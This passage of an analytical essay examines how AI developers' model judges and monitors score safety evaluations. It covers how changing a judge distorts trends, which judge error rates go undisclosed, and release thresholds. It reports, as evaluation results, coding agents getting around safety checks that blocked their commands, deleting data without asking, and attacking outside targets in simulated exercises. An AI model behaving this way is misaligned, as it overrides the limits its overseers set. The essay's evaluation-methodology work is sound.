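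OpenAI's September card probably reuses the April card's HealthBench figures for GPT-5.5 as comparison values. All twelve numbers match, including the mean response lengths, which would almost certainly have differed slightly if the model had generated new responses. Reusing the figures is harmless if the scoring stayed the same, and gives readers a consistent series from April to September, but if the scoring changed, different judges scored the old and new models in that table.

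In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI listed two versions of an earlier model with dates in their names, gpt-5-instant-aug15 and gpt-5-instant-oct3, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to. If developers dated their graders in the same way, readers could also see whether two cards used the same grader.

### Figures that look like trends

OpenAI also forecasts how often a new model will break its policies in ordinary use. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the last response again, and labels the result automatically. For harassment, the forecasts in three successive cards work out as follows:

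| Model | Forecast harassment violations per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.6 |

The forecast rate for GPT-5.6 is less than a sixth of the rate for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 may not be that much safer in this respect. The GPT-5.5 forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and the GPT-5.6 forecast used conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, so people may have asked for different things. The labels could also account for the drop, since a labeller that raised one fewer false alarm in every 2,100 responses would produce all of it. In the April card, OpenAI called the pipeline experimental and reported that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI detected these by having GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite responses to its own traffic and comparing the rates with those of the originals.

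Rates of misaligned behaviour by coding agents are even more misleading to compare across cards. OpenAI uses a monitor, another kind of judge, to rate each agent's final turn from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In April, the severity 3 rate was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In September, it was 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 13 times as high.

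Between the two cards, OpenAI increased the number of categories the monitor tracks from 6 to 11. In an experiment reported in the April card, OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's prompt. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Adding descriptions could move cases from 2 to 3 even if the agents behaved the same. The tasks also differed, so readers can't tell from the cards whether GPT-5.6 Sol behaved worse than GPT-5.5.

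The comparison within the September card is much stronger. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the same 54,218 tasks and rated both with one monitor, which flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's at severity 3. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. False alarms could make the improvement look smaller than it is. If 20 of each model's flags were false, the true counts would be 53 and 14, a reduction of 74% instead of the reported 53%.

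### A test suite that changed within weeks

OpenAI revised five of Astra's alignment tests less than three weeks after it published the card. One of them measures how often a coding agent tries to get around a safety check that has just blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol does this in 5% of runs according to the main text, but in 7.3% according to an appendix that OpenAI added on September 22 for two smaller models.

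OpenAI handled the change well in several respects. It kept the original results, added notes in both places, and ran Astra and the comparison models on the new versions of the tests. But it described them only as "slightly updated", so readers can't tell whether the tasks, the grader or chance raised Sol's rate by almost half.

Readers can also choose the wrong figure for a comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, appears only in the appendix, with a rate of 4.3%. Sol's rate on the same version of the test is 3 points higher, but a reader who compares Luna's rate with the 5% given for Sol in the main text would think the two models are almost equal.

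The main content-safety metric also changed in September. Until August it was not_unsafe, which checked the model's output. The new metric, safe completion rate, checks "response and actions". OpenAI doesn't say whether this is only a new name or whether the metric now counts harmful actions that the old one didn't.

Later documents continue the pattern. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, list a test called Blocker Deception where the September card listed Coding Deception. The contents don't show whether OpenAI renamed the test or replaced it. OpenAI has also released a card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Since GPT-6 Astra has two sets of scores for some of these tests, readers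 need to know which set OpenAI used for the comparison.

### Graders with names and measured errors

OpenAI names some of its judges. To check open-ended factual answers for the GPT-5 card, it used its model o3 to list the claims in each response and then look them up with a browsing tool. OpenAI described both steps and put the exact prompts in an appendix, so an outsider could come close to repeating the procedure as long as o3 remained available.

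In the March 2026 card, OpenAI named GPT-4o as the judge in a bias test that compares responses to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI said GPT-4o's ratings had proved consistent with human ratings, but gave no figures and no date for the GPT-4o snapshot.

Developers less often report their graders' errors. For another factuality test in the GPT-5 card, people checked the grader's verdicts on individual claims and agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, which is a good reason not to treat the human labels as perfect. Readers still can't correct the hallucination rate, because many combinations of missed errors and false alarms would produce 75% agreement.

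The April card comes closer to what a reader needs. The monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of the severity 3 cases in a set of 21 real transcripts, each rated 10 times, and 69% of 63 borderline cases. OpenAI gives the sample sizes, so readers can see how uncertain the first figure is. Repeated ratings of one transcript add little information about new ones, so even if the monitor had caught all 21, its true miss rate could be as high as 13%. The card doesn't give the monitor's false-positive rate, an omission that matters more when only one turn in 10,000 is flagged.

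False positives have an especially large effect on OpenAI's jailbreak results. An attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if none of them succeeds. In the August card, OpenAI points out that with many attempts, the grader has to be as robust as the model. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the model would pass a 100-attempt test only 61% of the time. A grader with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise this to 90%. OpenAI describes these results as "directional rather than definitive" and expects the comparison between models to change as it improves the test.

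OpenAI's best explanation of a grader problem concerns two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking seemed to do worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both. OpenAI read some of the disputed cases and found that two judges were applying different standards. In one test, the monitor flagged reasoning that mentioned and seemed to use a planted hint, while a second grader checked whether the hint affected the final answer and often found that it hadn't. The March card explained that this mismatch probably caused much of the decline, and OpenAI dropped both tests until it could repair them.

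### Google's table of differences

Google's model cards are shorter. For its internal safety tests, Google publishes no scores, only the difference between the new model and an earlier one. The table combines Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Automated test | 2.5 Deep Think vs. 2.5 Pro, August 2025 | 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro, November 2025 | 3.1 Pro vs. 3.0 Pro, February 2026 |
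|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | −16.3% | −10.4% | +0.10% |
| Multilingual safety | −1.0% | +0.2% | +0.11% |
| Image-to-text safety | +2.1% | +3.1% | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3% | +7.9% | +0.02% |
| Fifth test | −9.9% (instruction following) | +3.7% (unjustified refusals) | −0.08% (unjustified refusals) |

A positive figure in the cards is an improvement for tone, as a footnote confirms, but probably a regression for safety. Although the cards describe both as changes "in performance", Google adds "non-egregious" to the positive safety figures, which makes sense only if they are increases in violations. The −0.33% on image-to-text safety is therefore probably an improvement. The original tables mark improvements in green and regressions in red, so a reader who copies the numbers into a spreadsheet loses that information.

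A table that gives only differences keeps readers from comparing levels across successive cards and mistaking a new judge for a trend. But readers also can't tell how large a problem remains. If the figures are percentage points of a violation rate, the −16.3% means Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least 16.3% of that test, because a rate can't fall below zero. No similar reasoning helps with a difference of 0.33 points.

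### What a difference of 0.33 points can show

Google doesn't publish the sample sizes or margins of error for these Gemini results. If each model answered 10,000 image prompts and the violation rate fell from 2% to 1.67%, the new model would have 33 fewer violations. The margin of error on that 0.33-point drop would be about 0.37 points, so the drop could be chance. Google would need about 26,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, and about 315,000 per model for a change of 0.10 points, like the one on text-to-text safety. Giving both models the same prompts can lower these numbers.

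The starting rate matters just as much. If the rate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.17%, two thirds of the violations would have disappeared, and the same 0.33-point drop would be well outside the margin of error of 0.16 points. Without the starting rate, readers can't distinguish this important improvement from the possible fluke in the previous example.

The judge adds another uncertainty that more prompts would not remove. One extra false alarm for every 300 acceptable responses from the older model would produce the whole difference. The studies of safety judges described earlier found that judges' error rates can vary that much between models.

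Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3.0 Pro on both safety and tone. If the plus and minus signs in its table mean what they probably mean, two of the three safety results got slightly worse and one got slightly better, for an average improvement of 0.04 points. The table supports the more modest conclusion that the tests found no sizeable change.

### The same warning in three cards

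Google says it keeps refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, and that it also updates the prompts. The results therefore come from "improved evaluations" and are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers can learn from this what kind of change to expect in the judge, which they can't learn from OpenAI's general list.

But the explanation is nearly identical in all three cards, so readers can't tell whether Google changed the tests again between November and February or left the old text in place. Other parts of the February card are clearly left over from earlier versions. A footnote still says that the tone result is relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the column compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.0 Pro. Another footnote, present since August, says that the types of evaluation have stayed the same, but by November a test of unjustified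 refusals had replaced the one for instruction following.

If the tests did change each time, readers can't combine the columns. Deep Think's −16.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's −10.4% have the same baseline model, but readers can't conclude from them that Deep Think was 5.9 points safer. They also can't add −10.4% and +0.10% to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2.5 Pro, because changes measured by different judges may be on different scales.

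Google also has people review flagged content. In both the November and February cards, Google DeepMind reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is evidence that the new models had not started producing many extreme responses that the judge could recognize, but the statement combines two very different findings. If 90 of 100 losses were false positives, the judge was mostly wrong and the model is safer than its score suggests, whereas if those 90 were mild but real violations, the judge was right and the model did get worse.

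The review may also be one-sided. Finding false positives among the losses makes the new model look better, but the older model's score contains false positives too, and some of the new model's apparent gains may come from them. To treat both models equally, reviewers would have to read a sample of flagged responses from each, as well as some unflagged responses to find violations the judge missed. Google's manual red teaming, in which specialist teams try to provoke bad behaviour, covers part of this gap. Those teams found Gemini 3.1 Pro's content safety similar to that of 3.0 Pro, which fits the small differences in the table.

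### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Each of Anthropic's Petri scores for misaligned behaviour depends on three models: the one under evaluation, the one that converses with it, and the judge. If Anthropic replaced the model that holds the conversations, the evaluated model would face different pressure and might behave differently, which could change its score even if the judge stayed the same.

Rescoring old transcripts can separate only some of these effects. Suppose a model's mean score is 2.0 in one card, where higher is worse, and its successor's is 1.6 in the next, after both the judge and the model that conducts the test conversations changed. If the new judge gives the old transcripts 2.3, the change of judge raised the score by 0.3 and the new conversations lowered it by 0.7. That drop combines the effects of the new tested model and the new model conducting the conversations. To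 compare the tested model with its predecessor, Anthropic would also have to test the predecessor with the new helper models. Readers need to know which snapshot of each helper model was used in both cards to tell whether this extra test was necessary.

Petri is open source, so outsiders who doubt its judge can try another one, which they can't do with a private test. But tests that use Petri can follow different procedures. The UK AI Security Institute used an internal version of Inspect Petri to test whether Astra would attack outside targets during simulated security exercises. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 after the institute made the ban on internet access more explicit. These results are shares of runs, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's mean ratings. The wording of the scenario also affected them more than most changes of judge would.

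### What the cards disclose about each judge

The next table compares six metrics from OpenAI and Google. A "no" means the card doesn't give the information with the results, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Metric | Judge named | Prompt published | Error rates given | Earlier models rerun | Change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Production Benchmarks | No | No | No | Yes, in their latest versions | Only a general warning |
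| OpenAI, open-ended factuality (GPT-5) | Yes, o3 | Yes | No | Yes | New test |
| OpenAI, bias by user's name (GPT-5.4) | Yes, GPT-4o without a date | No | No, only "consistent with human ratings" | Yes | No change reported |
| OpenAI, HealthBench (GPT-5.5) | No | No | No | Scores recomputed | Length adjustment yes, new implementation no |
| OpenAI, misaligned coding agents (GPT-5.5) | No | No | Share of known cases caught, but no false-positive rate | Yes, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Only that the monitor is "improved" |
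| Google, content safety | No | No | No, only a summary of the manual review | The comparison model only | Only that the evaluations are "improved" |

The "earlier models rerun" column is the most complete, and it helps readers compare models within a card. The columns needed to compare results between cards are mostly empty, especially for content-safety metrics. Confidentiality could explain some of these gaps, since a published grading prompt might help people get around the policy. It is a weaker reason to omit a grader's version date or error rates, which reveal little about how to fool the grader.

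## What a publisher owes its readers

A publisher can work out what to disclose by listing the mistakes that readers would otherwise make. The examples so far suggest six items:

| What the publisher should disclose | Mistake that it prevents |
|---|---|
| The full judge configuration behind each score | Comparing scores from two judges as if they came from one |
| The judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, with the number of human labels behind each | Taking the share of flagged responses for the share of violations |
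| The number of unreadable verdicts for each model, and how the publisher counted them | Mistaking a parsing problem for a change in the model |
| The date of each run | Trusting scores from a period when the vendor had silently changed the judge |
| Both judges' scores on the same outputs | Crediting a new model with a change that the new judge caused |
| A visible mark at each break in series | Reading a trend across the break |

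The configuration has to include the judge's exact snapshot. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent's records contain enough evidence to answer questions about its decisions, requires anyone who uses a model as a judge to report the model family, the prompt version, the variation between repeated judgments, and how often the output was malformed. These are useful, but the family is too broad to identify the judge behind a series of scores. In Zhang and Yang's experiment, switching between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which belong to the same family, changed 37% of the top-rated research proposals.

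Error rates are hard to interpret without sample sizes. A publisher could report a sensitivity of 90% after the judge caught 9 of 10 violations or 90 of 100. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98% in the first case, and from about 83% to 94% in the second. A judge that wrongly flags none of 100 acceptable responses could still have a false-positive rate of almost 3%.

Readers also need to know which models wrote the labelled responses, because a new model's responses can differ from them in formatting, wording and length all at once. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents open-source software for testing judges, warns that a judge's agreement with people on a small validation set gives limited assurance about how it will handle such changes.

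The publisher should count unreadable verdicts separately for each model. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses from each of two models, but returns unreadable verdicts for 50 of the older model's responses and 10 of the newer model's. If the publisher treats unreadable verdicts as violations, the violation rate is 7.0% for the older model and 3.0% for the newer one, so the newer model looks far safer even though the judge flagged the same number of responses from both.

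People reuse charts and tables without their footnotes, so a publisher has to mark a break in the scores within the chart or table itself. In a chart, the publisher can leave a gap in the line. In a data file, it can give the scores before and after the break different series names.

### The audit trail that Yang and colleagues propose

Yang and colleagues end their study of judge upgrades with a minimal audit trail, a list of what every report based on a model judge should contain. They wrote it mainly for comparisons between two answers, so some items need adapting for a violation rate:

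| Risk | What Yang and colleagues ask for | Equivalent for a violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judges scored different items | Number of valid items, number with readable verdicts, treatment of ties | Number of responses sent to the judge, read by the parser and left out |
| Parser errors | Parser success rate and fallback rule | The same |
| Bias towards an answer's position or length | Results after swapping the two answers and after adding padding | Results after adding padding |
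| Votes that share errors | The correlation between errors as well as the number of votes | The same, for panels |
| Effects of a debate between judges | Raw outputs, parser status and the verdict of each round | The same, if the judges debate |
| Overconfident statistics | Paired tests, a correction for making many tests, and uncertainty intervals | The same, with both judges scoring the same responses |

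The item on votes prevents a publisher from presenting a large panel as strong evidence. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same Qwen3 model repeatedly, its errors on LLMBar had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972. By the usual formula for correlated observations, K votes with correlation ρ are worth K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ) independent votes. Five votes from such a judge are therefore worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from the MiniMax models, whose correlation was about 0.7, are worth about 1.3. Readers who see only "five votes" would probably think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

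The debate item comes from a gap in the study's records. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The discussion may have caused this rise. But the pipeline defaults to a vote for answer A when it can't read a verdict, so if the small model's first verdicts were often unreadable, part of the rise would be recovery from those default votes. Yang and colleagues kept neither the raw outputs nor a record of parsing failures, so they can't separate the two effects, and they treat the result as a reason to keep better logs.

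Their list suits a single report better than a published series. It omits the judge's snapshot, the date of the run and scores from an overlap period. It also has no separate entries for sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which a reader needs to correct a violation rate. Adding these items would address most of the mistakes in the first table.

### What existing guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is voluntary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It says "Evaluation of outputs should always be comparable", which means using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It also says evaluators should check automated scores "against human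 judgements on a representative sample", keep the judge's logs, and record the scoring configuration.

A representative sample is good for estimating the judge's false-positive rate, since most responses are acceptable. When violations are rare, the sample contains too few of them to estimate sensitivity well, so the publisher needs extra violations from another source and should tell readers where it got them.

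The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a violation rate measures. It also doesn't cover what evaluators should do when they can no longer use the same grader. Under its versioning scheme, evaluators should raise the first number for significant changes to an evaluation's design and the last for bug fixes, but the scheme doesn't specify which number to raise for a new judge. Fixing a parser would presumably count as a bug fix, even if it changed scores.

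The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary use and invited comments until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results from both judges would help a good deal when a publisher changes judges, because readers could count the changed verdicts themselves. In the earlier changelog example, judge B flagged 143 fewer of the first model's responses than judge A did, but 213 verdicts changed.

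The draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers want NIST to make it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. Outsiders who have the transcripts can rescore old results with a judge of their choice, without depending on the publisher to do it.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Exact reproduction becomes impossible if a vendor withdraws the model used as the judge, so a developer that depends on a vendor's model for its scores has a practical reason to keep its outputs and test a replacement early.

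*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should disclose "the prompt and model-version for the secondary LLM used as a judge", how far people audited the judge's verdicts, and any conflicts of interest. It doesn't discuss what to publish when the judge changes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, with a checklist for tests of dangerous capabilities. If people graded a test, the checklist calls for the level of agreement between them. If a model graded it, the checklist calls for the base model, any modifications and the grading process, but only for a statement of "whether the autograder was compared" to people or to other automated graders. A developer could satisfy that item alone by answering "yes", without giving any error rate.

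The clearest request about replacing judge models came from outside government, in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) by the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations. The letter describes a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. The Alliance found that the judge model's possible withdrawal was a significant operational problem, and it asked NIST to include "documented contingency procedures for judge model replacement" in the monitoring of high-stakes systems. A publisher with such procedures could choose and test a second judge before it needs one, which matters when a vendor gives less than two weeks' notice, as xAI did.

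### Three guarantees that a publisher can offer

Disclosure lets careful readers avoid bad comparisons, but most readers want to know whether they can read the series as a trend. A publisher can promise one of three things: that the same judge scored every model, that it will rescore all earlier models whenever the judge changes, or that it will mark every break in the series without converting the old scores.

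Suppose that three successive models truly violate a policy in 1%, 2% and 3% of their responses, and that the publisher would like to replace judge A with judge B before scoring the third. The promise determines what readers see:

| Promise | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge throughout | 2.88% | 3.76% | 4.64% |
| Earlier values rescored | 1.45% | 2.39% | 3.34% |
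| Breaks marked, no conversion | 2.88% | 3.76% | New series: 3.34% |
| None | 2.88% | 3.76% | 3.34% |

If the publisher promises nothing, the third model appears safer than the second. Keeping judge A or rescoring with judge B would show the steady rise. Marking the break would not show whether the third model is better or worse, but it would at least keep readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

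A promise to use the same judge throughout is simple but hard to keep. A publisher that depends on a vendor for its judge can say that past scores came from the same judge, but it can't promise that future ones will. A publisher that stores the judge's weights can keep using the same judge, but that judge may become less accurate as the models it scores change, so the publisher still has to check the judge's errors on recent responses.

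A publisher can improve its judge and rescore earlier outputs if it keeps every output and the policy stays the same. But rescoring changes published numbers. Someone who quoted 3.76% for the second model will later find 2.39%, so the publisher should keep the old values available with their version number and explain that the new ones are revisions.

Marking breaks in a series requires the least work, but it becomes less useful the more often the judge changes. If the judge changes with every model, each series contains a single value and readers can't compare models. A publisher that chooses this option should limit how often it replaces the judge, or rescore the previous model with each new judge so that every series starts with two values.

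A publisher could also combine these promises by keeping the judge while it is available and accurate, rescoring the archive when it has to replace the judge, and marking a break only if rescoring is impossible. It should announce this order in advance. Otherwise it could choose whichever option makes its latest model look best.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers could train their models towards a known judge, which is a serious reason for publishers to keep some details private, especially the judge's identity and prompt. This concern hardly applies to run dates, counts of unreadable verdicts, error rates or marks at breaks in the series, because none of these helps a developer find responses the judge will miss. Secrecy also can't prevent such training when the publisher is the developer.

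A publisher can release hashes of the details that need protection. It computes separate hashes for the model snapshot, the prompt, the threshold and the parser, and prints all four beside each score. If only the parser's hash changes between two releases, readers learn that the publisher changed the parser, but not how it works. However, there are few plausible snapshots and thresholds, so an outsider could hash each one and look for a match. The publisher can prevent this by adding a long secret string to each component before hashing, and can keep the string the same across releases so that readers can still compare the hashes.

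The publisher can later give the original files to an auditor, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that nobody has edited the record. This doesn't prove that the publisher ran the configuration in the files. For that, the auditor would need to see the logs or rerun the judge on a sample of stored outputs.

A publisher can also wait until it retires a judge and then release the parts of the configuration it no longer uses. In the earlier changelog entry, judge B kept judge A's prompt, threshold and parser, so publishing A's full configuration would reveal most of B's. The publisher could release the name of A's snapshot as soon as it retired A, but would have to hold back the prompt until it wrote a new one.

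McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of a public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. An auditor could state, for example, that the same judge configuration scored both models and that the published error rates come from the labels it inspected. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the system's developer.

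The objection that disclosure exposes test content is weaker, because none of the six items requires the publisher to print a test prompt. Item-level results can consist of a number for each response and the verdict from each judge. ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold hazardous material, jailbreak methods and a large share of test questions that developers could train on. It suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, possibly with synthetic examples.

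Some testers avoid the problem by keeping the data away from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that scores models on datasets the developers can't access, beginning with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. A similar arrangement for content safety would protect both the prompts and the judge. Its operator would have to publish the same facts about a change of judge as any other publisher, since outsiders would have even fewer ways to detect the change.

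Some of these items take far more time and money than others. The publisher's software already has the configuration, the date and the number of unreadable verdicts, and marking a break takes minutes. Overlap scores need extra judge calls, but these can be cheap. At SpeechMap's figure of $0.66 per evaluated model, running its new judge on the responses of all 269 models would cost about $178. Human labels are the main expense. If three people each label 1,100 responses at two minutes per response, the work takes 110 hours in total, and hazardous material may require specialists.

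The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. For a series of safety scores, the practices that take the fewest resources should come first because they prevent the worst comparisons. A publisher that can't afford enough labels should still disclose the few it has and the wide intervals that result. A developer whose score decides whether it may release a product has less reason to claim that labelling costs too much.

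### When the judge decides a release

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model with a violation rate above 2.5%. Its first model actually violates the policy in 1% of its responses. On the same set of responses, the measured rate is 2.88% with judge A, so the model fails, and 1.45% with judge B, so it passes. The two judges lead to opposite decisions for any limit from 1.45% up to just below 2.88%.

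Judge B is more accurate, but whether the model should pass depends on what the developer meant by the 2.5% limit. If it chose the limit after looking at judge A's scores, the limit already allowed for A's many false positives. A reported 2.5% from judge A corresponds to a true violation rate of (2.5 − 2) / 0.88, or 0.57%, while the same score from judge B corresponds to (2.5 − 0.5) / 0.945, or 2.12%. Keeping the limit after switching to judge B would therefore let the developer release models with almost four times as many violations as before.

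| What the developer does with the limit | Highest passing score from judge B | Highest true rate allowed | First model (1.45% from judge B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the number 2.5% | 2.50% | 2.12% | Passes |
| Converts the limit from A's scale to B's | 1.04% | 0.57% | Fails |
| Applies the limit to the true rate | 2.86% | 2.50% | Passes |

If the limit always referred to the true rate, failing the model under judge A was a mistake, because the model's rate after correcting for A's errors is 1%, well below the 2.5% limit. The developer could then rightly release the model even without judge B.

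A limit on the true rate also has to allow for uncertainty. With 1,000 labelled acceptable responses and 100 labelled violations, judge A's corrected score is 1% with a margin of 1.0 points, so the whole interval is below the 2.5% limit. With only 200 acceptable responses, the margin grows to about 2.2 points and the upper end reaches 3.2%. A developer that requires the whole interval to be below the limit would then have to label more responses before releasing the model. This requirement gives the developer a reason to pay for a good set of labels.

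*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that measure AI's performance in different occupations, proposes a reporting standard for similar problems. A judge can put items in the correct order and still give scores that are too high or too low. Evaluators should therefore report the direction and size of the judge's bias, the full distribution of scores, and how often scores cross the threshold when it is set at different levels. For a release decision, the last item would show readers how close the model came to a different outcome.

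### Who should approve a new judge, and when

The developer in this example gains from the switch but may also have good reasons for it. Judge B makes fewer errors, and judge A's vendor might be about to withdraw it. A rule against replacing a judge before a release would sometimes force developers to keep a bad one. Who decides to replace the judge, and when they decide, matters more.

The safest time to change judges is before anybody has scored the new model with either one. The developer can compare the judges on labelled responses from earlier models, choose one, restate the limit on that judge's scale, and then score the new model. This is a form of preregistration, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers best practice and defines as documenting and approving experiments "before starting to onboard the model to be tested".

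A dated public announcement helps readers trust a change of judge. If the developer announces on August 1 that judge B will score all models tested from September 1, nobody can later suspect that a failed result prompted the change. The announcement should also include the new limit, since the developer could otherwise adjust it after seeing the results.

Advance approval also limits how many judges a developer can try. If each of five candidate judges has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent, a developer that tries all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that passes it. Judges tend to share errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 20%. A publisher should therefore disclose how many judges it tried, not just the one it selected.

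Sometimes a developer discovers a judge's faults only after a model has failed. The developer can then keep judge A and have people read the flagged responses and a sample of the unflagged ones to look for missed violations. This takes longer than switching judges, but it produces direct evidence about the disputed model, and the developer can use the labels to test judge B for later releases.

The person who approves the change should not be responsible for the launch. Inside a company, the approver could be a safety reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release date. An outside reviewer faces less pressure to launch but may still hope for more work from the developer. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer for this reason, and the same rule could cover anyone who approves a judge or a limit.

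Reviewers also need enough time. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often run and review tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Their checklist covers whether a report states which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. A developer that changes the judge could likewise report when it proposed the change, when a reviewer approved it, and when the developer first saw the new model's score.

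The reviewer should apply the same standard whether a change of judge improves or worsens the result. If judge A had passed the model and judge B had failed it, the developer would need equally strong evidence to keep A. A record of past approvals would show whether a company replaced its judges mainly when they produced inconvenient scores.

### Anthropic's reworded weapons threshold

A similar dispute arose over a threshold that doesn't involve a judge. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold, CB-2, for models that could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. The old wording concerned whether a model could help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a few world-leading specialists.

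Anthropic called this change a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, but a critic of the card argued that it was a revision that raised the threshold. If the critic is right, a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have met the old one.

The critic gets some support from the test for policy edits described earlier, which is whether careful people would classify some cases differently under the new text. A model that greatly speeds up a weapons team's work but can't replace the specialist the team lacks could, on an ordinary reading, meet the old wording but not the new. Anthropic could reply that it had always meant the threshold to require a substitute for rare expertise, and that the old text described this intention badly. Outsiders can't settle this without a record of the intention from before the change.

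As with the release limit, the organization that reworded the threshold had an interest in the result. Printing both wordings, as Anthropic did, at least lets outsiders compare them for themselves.

A threshold written in words has no false-positive rate, and no formula can convert a verdict under the old wording into one under the new, but reviewers can still assess the same model under both. If people outside Anthropic applied each wording to the same evidence about Claude Opus 4.8, comparing the verdicts would show whether the rewording changed the outcome for that release.
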